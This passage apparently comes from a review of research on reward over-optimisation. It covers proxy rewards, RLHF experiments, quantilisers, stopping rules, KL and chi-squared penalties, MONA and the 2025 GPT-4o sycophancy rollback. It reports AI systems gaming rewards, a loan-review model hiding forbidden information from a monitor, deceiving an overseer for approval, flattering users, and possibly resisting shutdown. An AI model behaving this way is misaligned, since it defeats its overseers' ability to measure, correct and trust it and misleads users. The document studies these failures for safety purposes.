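A smooth curve gives some warning, because someone measuring the gold reward can stop if it levels off before it falls. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulated tasks, rather than using a learned gold model, and wrote nine flawed versions of these rewards to serve as proxies. The tasks were driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid.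 Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some substituted a different measure for the intended one, and some covered only part of the area that mattered.

Pan and colleagues then trained agents of different sizes. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned less true reward. With four of those five, the drop was sudden.

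One of the sudden drops happened where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway could drive faster. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys. Stopping is a different plan rather than a more extreme form of merging, and extrapolating from the small agents' results would not have predicted it.

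The insulin task shows a gradual decline, but whether it counts as a failure depends on the choice of true goal. The proxy was protecting the patient from dangerously low blood sugar. Larger agents did this better but used more insulin, and at 32 cents a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the expected cost to a poorer patient. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger agent.

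In most cases the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even where pursuing the proxy did harm. This fits the earlier arguments that a good correlation in ordinary conditions is weak protection. The merging example was the only tested setting with a negative correlation, so it is poor evidence about proxies that usually agree with the goal.

Four of the proxies did no harm as the agents grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. More capable agents flew better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. The flaw in the proxy did not matter because the best way to satisfy the proxy also scored well in the game.

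Pan and colleagues also tried to spot failing agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, moderately good agent. They tested three such detectors on five sets of agents. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one set, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent's distance from the trusted agent's behaviour was therefore an unreliable sign of whether it was harmful.

These results seem to conflict with a finding of Gao and colleagues, who compared their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The results may differ because both language models could already write competent answers, and training only shifted them towards certain kinds. The agents in the simulations had to find a plan from scratch, and a larger network could find plans that a smaller one could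 not.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Developers usually have a fixed number of human comparisons and must decide how hard to optimise against a proxy trained on them. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one and tested it with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

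For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any number of draws. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On this curve, each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. The fit had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 would be perfect) when the labels had no noise, and about 0.95 to 0.96 when random noise had flipped a third of them.

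The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the formula (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The team added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied ones. The proxies with the least data had seen only two prompts.

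Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simple model of the problem. The model has a fixed set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The policy starts with no information about the rewards and learns only from M comparisons. Two separate limits apply to its average gain.

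One limit comes from the divergence K. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the reward above its mean, for some positive number t. Under the old policy, the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), because the rewards are normal. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

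This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. The gain is therefore at most σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt. At best, the policy picks the top one. Let Z be its reward above the mean, or zero if nothing suitable is above the mean. Since e^(tZ) is no greater than 1 plus the sum of the corresponding terms for the suitable responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best t, as before, gives a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both limits must hold, so

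gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

While K is below ln(1 + 2pM), the divergence is the tighter limit, and the policy may be able to gain by moving farther. Above that point, the data are the tighter limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to set K near the logarithm of pM, since less optimisation misses gains and more risks optimising for the proxy's errors. If p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats, equivalent to taking the best of about 16,000 draws. Ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats and raises the ceiling by an eighth.

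The advice is hard to turn into a number because nobody knows p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to another. If p were 0.01% instead of 1%, the same data would support only about 4.1 nats. The rule is more useful for adjusting a stopping point than for choosing one. A developer who has found a good stopping point can expect to move it only slightly after collecting much more data.

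A ceiling on the gain does not prove that the gold reward will fall. In their proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. For any policy, the average score from this proxy equals the expected gold reward, so optimising the proxy harder could never reduce the expected gold reward. It would rise until the policy had used all the information in the comparisons, then stay level. A decline requires a proxy that gives high scores to bad responses about which it has little information, and the theorem doesn't show how often that happens. The fits don't show whether the gold reward falls either, because they cover only the height of the peak, not its position or what follows it.

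### More accurate judges and looser limits

Testing proxies on a fixed set of examples may not show developers which one to use. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it could, since proxies with similar errors on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate proxy often trained the worse policy.

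Raychev and colleagues studied short-story writing. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. The proxies were language models that judged which of two stories was better. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges' verdicts matched the gold model's more often at every size. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train policies, generating new pairs of stories from the current policy at every step. They measured the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn wins and losses into a single number.

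The judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap was 126 points, enough to win about two contests in three. In a separate trial, the team trained policies with versions of one reasoning judge saved at different stages of its training. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

The team measured accuracy on stories written by people, but the policies soon began writing a different kind of story. Even two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself is the cause, because the team also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. They ran each setting only once, and chance could explain the gap in three of the eight.

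Over-optimisation was easy to see under the reasoning judges. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the judge's rating rose from about 1,810 to 1,970 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies peaked earlier. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one near step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended. This is closer to the pattern in the simulated tasks than to what Gao and colleagues found. But the largest policy also reached the highest peak gold rating, so a developer who could stop training in time would still have preferred it.

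Holding a policy close to its base does not always help. Raychev and colleagues tested five values of a setting that controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point, using a judge that gave only verdicts. The strictest value produced a peak gold rating of 357, or about 378 if one later measurement is included, while the loosest reached 1,122. The improvement was not perfectly steady across the values in between, but the strictest value gave up most of the available gain and avoided no visible loss.

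The policies in this test trained for only 260 steps, and judges of this kind had caused smaller declines than the reasoning judges in the other runs. The policy with the loosest limit might have declined in a longer run. The result therefore shows that stricter limits are not automatically better, but it doesn't show that loose limits are safe. How much optimisation is too much depends on the judge, the policy and the length of training.

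Caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in a later stage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a two-stage experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the offline stage, the model learned from a fixed set of preferences, with limits of varying strictness on how far it could move from its starting point. It then trained online against reward models, with correct answers to school mathematics problems as the true goal. Each stricter limit in the offline stage led to more reward hacking online. The usual theory predicts less, because a model kept close to its starting point stays within the range where the reward models are reliable. This is one experiment with one model, but it measured the true goal exactly, so an error in a gold model can't explain the result.

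### Whether fresh data moves the peak

All these experiments kept the proxy fixed while the policy changed. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the proxy. If unfamiliar outputs cause the decline, retraining should delay it.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the effect. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Every round then contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

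d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term is the benefit of retraining, which moves the peak k times as far from the start and makes it k times as high, so that each round stops where a single proxy would have peaked. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same between rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their models were small, with 7 billion parameters in the gold model, 70 or 160 million in the proxies and 410 million in the policy. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its base, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. The best results came from training each new proxy on all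 the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the base each round.

Part of that improvement must come from having four times as much data. But proxies trained only on the latest comparisons, a set no larger than the first round's, also prevented the collapse. Data from the relevant range of outputs therefore helped, apart from its quantity. This supports the view that unfamiliar outputs caused much of the original failure.

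The gains from fresh data shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues started each policy from the previous one, it over-optimised in the early rounds and a better proxy did not correct this. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Gao and colleagues also assume in their formula that the policy continues between rounds, but that each round is short enough to end before the damage occurs. Retraining seems to work well when each round stops early or starts again from the base policy, and badly when it comes after the policy has over-optimised.

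New proxies can also have new faults. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, on counselling conversations and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 steps, while an outside counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and an outside writing benchmark from 58.9 to 54.8. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The team listed the habits that the reward model seemed to favour and retrained it on them, but this did not prevent further hacking. When another language model looked for new habits every five steps and the system penalised them during training, the benchmarks ended higher, at 3.80 and 60.5.

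The next step is to update the proxy continuously, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move towards training the reward model and the policy together. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different rates of updating in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a policy with 9 billion parameters and simulated human raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version collected all its comparisons from the base policy before training. Another retrained from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, and others updated the policy and its reward model after every batch. The best of these, which also selected comparisons where its reward model was uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the first version achieved with 200,000.

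Yet earlier methods that updated continuously collapsed after some number of batches, despite a constant supply of fresh data. Lower learning rates only delayed the collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by changing the training rule to add a small positive amount to every signal the policy receives. This change doesn't give the reward model any new information. So at least some of the collapse probably came from the way the policy learned rather than from errors in the proxy, and a falling gold reward is not always a case of Goodhart's law.

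Fresh data therefore moves the peak, usually making it higher and later, though no experiment here moved it so far that optimisation could not reach it. This gives some support to taking many small steps with a new proxy for each, provided that the reviews come before the policy has been optimised too far.

### When the gold reward is wrong

The gold reward is itself a proxy, and the riddle shows how it can fail. The gold model gave 0.48 to the sponge, the right answer, and 0.55 to the pothole. Its scores put the best of 30,000 draws above the best of 10, though most people would disagree.

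Raychev and colleagues checked their own gold model more directly. They used a different, larger language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training in two of their settings. It chose the stories from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from training with the verdict-only judge had the same opening line at the point where the gold model rated them highest. This repetition might not bother someone reading a single story, but it would be a problem for anyone who needed a thousand.

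Errors in the gold model can shift the apparent peak in either direction. The gold model, the proxies and the policies in that experiment all came from one family of language models, so they may share biases that people don't have. Optimising for a shared bias would raise both the proxy and gold scores, and the true decline would start earlier than the gold scores showed. A gold model can also score good but unusual writing too low, so that its scores fall where people would see no decline. The experiments depend most on the gold model far from the base policy, where its reliability is least certain.

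The basic pattern also appears without gold models. The true reward fell in Pan and colleagues' simulations, where a formula defined it, and human labellers disliked the over-optimised summaries of Reddit posts. The exact position of a peak measured with a gold model is much less reliable than the finding that a peak exists.

The design also leaves out failures in which the labels themselves miss something people care about. The proxy is an imperfect copy of the gold model, and everything the gold model rewards can affect the labels. People who write labels may overlook things they would care about if they noticed them, and OpenAI acknowledges that even human preferences can fail to capture what matters. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and intentions the main limitation of their work. If a policy sacrificed something that the gold model also ignored, both curves would keep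 rising.

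## Trials of methods that limit optimisation

If a proxy is reliable near ordinary behaviour but unreliable far from it, designers who limit the search should keep most of the gain and avoid most of the harm. Researchers have proposed several methods, which limit different things, but with all of them someone must decide how strict the limit should be.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

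In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed an agent called a quantiliser. It starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person in the same position would be to take each one. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. When q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to things the person might conceivably do.

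The remaining actions originally had a total probability of q, so the quantiliser makes each of them 1/q times as likely. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If the person would cause a disaster once in a million tries, a quantiliser with q = 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, Taylor also proved that quantilisers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. Best-of-100, for example, also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but if proxy scores follow a bell curve, its choice averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for a quantiliser with q = 1%.

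The earlier example with rare errors shows that a quantiliser's results depend heavily on q. One option in 1,000 was worth −10, but the proxy usually scored it far above the rest. The quantiliser's expected result is 1.6 with q = 10%, about 1.9 with q = 3%, 1.4 with q = 1% and −9.8 with q = 0.1%. At q = 1%, the chance of choosing a faulty option rises from one in 1,000 to about one in ten, which is nearly the maximum the bound allows.

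A quantiliser is marginal in the sense that it takes actions somebody might ordinarily take. Those actions can still have large effects; for example, a quantiliser that imitates a finance minister will write national budgets.

Quantilisers also have an advantage over agents that aim for a good enough result. Such an agent might reach its target by building a maximiser and leaving the work to it. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will rarely do this if people rarely do it. The protection is weaker if the baseline comes from people who routinely hand their work to powerful AI systems.

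### When the quantiliser's bound fails

The bound is useless if ordinary behaviour is already risky. If a person causes an accident once in 100 tries, a quantiliser with q = 1% could cause one every time without breaking the bound.

Repetition also weakens the protection from quantilising. A risk of one in 10,000 per choice becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent choices, compared with 1% for the person. The risk can grow even more when choices combine. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual moves in a row, and a person makes each of them 1% of the time. The person would make all ten about once in 10²⁰ tries. If each move scores highest on the proxy, an agent that quantilises every move separately with q = 1% will make all ten every time. An agent that quantilises over complete ten-move plans raises the risk only to one in 10¹⁸.

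*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole policies, for problems with finitely many situations and actions. It replaces the unknown harm from an action with an unknown penalty in the reward. The running time of its algorithm grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so calculating a good policy of this kind is not much harder than ordinary optimisation. Designers must still find a trustworthy baseline for long sequences of actions, which is harder than finding one for single actions.

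The bound also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse than its score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers a proxy that can underrate actions too. Suppose 99% of ordinary actions are one unit better than their scores, and the 1% with the highest scores are 99 units worse. The errors average out to zero, so ordinary behaviour looks safe. But a quantiliser with q = 1% chooses only from the overrated actions, so it does 99 units worse than its score. If there is no limit on how far the proxy can underrate actions, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

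Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks by ranking human demonstrations and training a network to imitate the best ones. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the optimiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the optimiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely.

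Quantilisers beat the optimiser in all three tasks, but only the hopping robot's quantiliser with q = 1% clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball should in theory have gone best, because it was the only task where the guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain why it didn't, since Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of hopping but only 380 pinball games, and 1% of those is about four games. The experiments are good evidence that quantilisers avoid the worst results of maximising a bad proxy, but much weaker evidence that they improve on the people they copy.

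### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Designers can also run the search at full strength and stop it before the true reward starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derived a stopping rule from a geometric explanation of why this fall happens.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. The proxy and the true reward therefore each rise steadily in a fixed direction. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, because frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with how one situation leads to another.

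The same thing can happen in two dimensions to a walker in a field. Her true goal is to get as far east as possible, but the proxy rewards her for moving 60 degrees north of east. At first, every metre takes her half a metre east. Then she reaches a straight fence running from north-west to south-east. She can still raise the proxy by 0.26 per metre by following the fence north-west, but every metre now takes her 0.71 metres west. The fence has changed where the proxy leads her, although the proxy is as accurate as before. The society of happiness and beauty had the same problem when its spare resources ran out.

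Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true goal is at most θ. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, the worst possible goal makes an angle of φ + θ with the path. The true reward may start to fall once that sum passes 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that

cos φ < sin θ

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of its gain in open ground. Designers can measure this fraction without seeing the true reward, and they stop optimising when it drops below sin θ. If θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87 and the walker stops at the fence, where the fraction is 0.26. If θ is 10 degrees, the threshold is 0.17 and she can safely continue, because she is still making progress toward every goal within 10 degrees of the proxy.

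Because the rule guards against the worst case, it can also prevent moves that would have helped. With θ at 60 degrees, the true goal might instead have been 60 degrees to the other side of the proxy, and following the fence would then have taken her almost straight towards it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, trees, a cliff edge and random networks of up to 512 situations. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, true reward fell as optimisation increased. The figure depends on how they made the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. Falls were smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward and when the agent gave less weight to future reward.

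The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost about 10% of the true reward on average in the random networks, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% at the cliff edge. These averages include runs where stopping helped, so ignoring the rule would usually have been better in these environments. If a fall could be disastrous, however, it might be reasonable to lose 44% of the reward to prevent one.

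The researchers could also calculate the angle exactly, because they had written both rewards. Outside a laboratory, someone has to estimate it from expert judgement or from the data behind the proxy. If the estimate is too low, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops, and if it is too high, the agent will stop too soon.

Designers can also use the stopping rule to decide when to obtain a more accurate proxy, then continue optimising from where they stopped. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this reaches the best policy if each new proxy reduces the uncertainty about the angle and that uncertainty eventually shrinks to zero. This gives designers a reason to review a proxy when they reach the stopping point, rather than on a fixed timetable.

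### Staying close to a base policy

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep an AI system near its base policy, but it can fail when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed two changes to the penalty.

The standard penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which also count the situations that each policy gets into. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range, which would increase an occupancy penalty.

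The second change replaces KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence. To calculate it, one divides the new frequency of each action in each situation by the old one, averages this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts 1. KL divergence uses the logarithm of this ratio, which is why it was only about 0.003 nats in the heavy-tailed example, even though the policy made huge errors vastly more common. The same policy's χ² divergence is about ten billion.

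These changes give a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). It follows that

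gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))

If the right side is positive, the true reward must have risen. The agent therefore maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ².

The bound is fairly strict. For a single choice whose proxy scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it picks from the top 1%, the right side of the bound is negative, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement, although the true reward might still rise.

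Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. Three came from Pan and colleagues' simulations, though in this version the true reward for diabetes care was the patient's health and the proxy emphasised the cost of insulin. The fourth was a chatbot with a large reward model as its true reward. The fifth was a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes and can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to have been watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

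| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

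With no penalty, the agents performed far worse than the base policy in every setting. The usual KL penalty prevented this everywhere, but it gave no real improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes settings. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the diabetes setting, but only 11% in the pandemic setting. The pandemic result shows how much improvement an agent can miss by staying close to a base policy that is far from the best one.

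The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for the chatbot because each reply is a single action, so the small difference there comes only from using χ². Laidlaw and colleagues left out training on the chatbot's true reward because they found that an agent could hack that reward too.

Occupancy penalties are harder to use, because designers have to train another network to estimate the divergence. One version, which counted situations but not actions, reached only −2.18 in the traffic setting with χ² divergence, hardly better than the base policy. With KL divergence its median was better, at −1.34, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

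An occupancy penalty comes closer than the other methods to limiting change in the world, since it discourages an agent from creating unusual situations. But it can only detect changes that appear in the designers' description of a situation. If the description of a patient covers blood sugar but not mood, a policy that makes patients miserable may look ordinary.

### Looking only one step ahead

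Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive many steps later, so an agent can learn long plans that nobody would have approved. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the agent's horizon instead of restricting how hard it searches.

At each step, the agent receives the immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training does not credit the action with any later rewards. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval for its current step, by deception if necessary.

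In one experiment on MONA, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. It earned reward first for tests that were valid and correct, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then wrote code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although both models received the same feedback at each step. In a second experiment, a model that reviewed loan applications learned to pass forbidden information to itself without alerting a monitor when it was trained the ordinary way, but not when it was trained with MONA.

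A third test varied the agent's horizon. The agent had to push one box into a hole on a grid, where a camera would see it and end the game. Agents with long horizons used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in, earning the reward twice. An agent that looked one step ahead, with accurate approval scores, did what the designers wanted. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the scores, agents with very short horizons could not finish the task and agents with long ones still cheated, but an intermediate horizon worked well. So the best horizon depends on how good the overseer's forecasts are.

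The approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of letting a fixed model finish the task, the agent learned to steer that model and the cheating came back. An overseer who waits to see results before approving a step therefore loses much of the protection.

MONA also can't prevent failures that take only one step. The programming model could have cheated in one step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The summariser that wrote nonsense about the fridge also failed in one step, so there were no later steps for MONA to remove. Designers must choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm on their own. The second condition may be hard to meet for a system that can do a great deal in one step.

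Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way gives up good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The score in Go measures the goal perfectly, so there was no reason to give up such moves. In a task with a flawed score, however, an incomprehensible move might be brilliant or a way of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and preferred better monitoring while people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

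### Planning for the worst, and tuning best-of-n

A pessimistic agent chooses the option with the best worst case, given what its designers know about the proxy's errors. Karwowski and colleagues derive one such method using the same angle θ as in their stopping rule. The method splits a policy's occupancy measure into a part that points along the proxy and a part at right angles to it. In suitable units, the agent maximises the first part minus tan θ times the second. When θ is 45 degrees, one unit of the second part cancels one unit of the first. This method searches all policies for the best guaranteed result, while the stopping rule only picks a point along one path. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty is similarly pessimistic, because the agent maximises a lower bound on its true improvement.

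Even with a pessimistic agent, someone has to judge how wrong the proxy could be. The agent will do nothing new if it considers every conceivable error, and will behave like an ordinary optimiser if it considers too few.

Designers using best-of-n can set the limit by trial. They check the winners at several values of n and keep the value that gives the best true results. They should check winners rather than random outputs, which seldom reveal a rare fault. In the example with one faulty option in 1,000, 200 winners of best-of-100 would include about 19 faulty ones, and the designers would know to reduce n.

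This works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose one output in a million causes a million units of harm and the proxy always ranks it first. Best-of-100 would choose it about once in 10,000 tries, so a check of 200 winners would almost certainly miss it, but the expected loss is about 100 units per choice, far more than the likely gain from selection.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's "chill optimization", in which people pursue a proxy only until the true goal begins to fall, requires less knowledge than the other methods. Neth compares it with Karwowski and colleagues' early stopping, which uses the proxy's rate of gain and an angle to stop the agent before any loss. Chill optimization needs no angle, but people have to notice a loss that has already begun.

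People can take a long time to notice harm even when it is immediate and has no other possible cause. Suppose they measure the true goal every month with a standard error of one unit, and stop once a straight line fitted to the results slopes downwards by more than two standard errors. If the goal falls by 0.05 units a month, they will typically need about 27 months to stop and will lose about 1.3 units. If a faster system makes the goal fall ten times as fast, they will typically stop sooner, after about six months, but will lose more, about 3 units. The decision to stop would be harder still if the harm appeared late or the fall could have another cause.

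For AI, the procedure also depends on being able to switch the system off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks it is easier to ensure that they can be switched off than to find the best proxy for every situation.

### Who sets the limit

In most of these trials, the people who set the limit had information that ordinary designers lack. Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one that earned the most true reward. Their results show how well a correctly set limit can work, but a company that cannot measure the true goal may not find the right setting.

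The choice of baseline matters just as much. Carey took the baseline from human players, Laidlaw and colleagues took their traffic baseline from a model of human driving, and MONA relies on an overseer's judgement. If a hospital used its own past decisions as the baseline for a quantiliser, the quantiliser would carry over any habit of undertreating certain patients, and selecting by a flawed proxy could make that habit more common.

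Designers also have a reason to loosen the limit, because doing so nearly always improves the score they can see. In the example with rare errors, the quantiliser's average proxy score rises from about 7 at q = 10% to 51 at q = 1% and 490 at q = 0.1%, while its true result falls from 1.6 to 1.4 and then to −9.8. A team that chose q by the proxy score would keep reducing it and end up optimising the proxy without a limit.

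## What AI systems in training and use have done

Companies that train commercial AI systems have no gold reward they can use to check whether they have optimised too far. Their systems' failures are evidence about proxies under real conditions, but are harder to interpret than the laboratory results because nobody was controlling or measuring the optimisation.

### An update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

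OpenAI trains these models with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

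A small change in weights can have this effect if the optimisation is strong. Suppose a model can answer candidly or flatteringly. Candid answers score 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while flattering answers score 0.9 and 0.8. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 1 − 0.5w and the flattering answer's is 0.9 − 0.1w. The totals are equal when w is 25%, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above that.

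For a model that began by giving the two kinds of answer equally often, raising w from 24% to 26% increases the share of flattering answers from 49% to 51% under weak optimisation pressure (λ = 10, in the notation of Goldilocks' Law) and from 2% to 98% under strong pressure (λ = 1,000).

OpenAI published neither its weights nor how far training had moved the model. So the episode shows that a modest change to a proxy can visibly change a system's behaviour, but not that weak optimisation was enough to do it.

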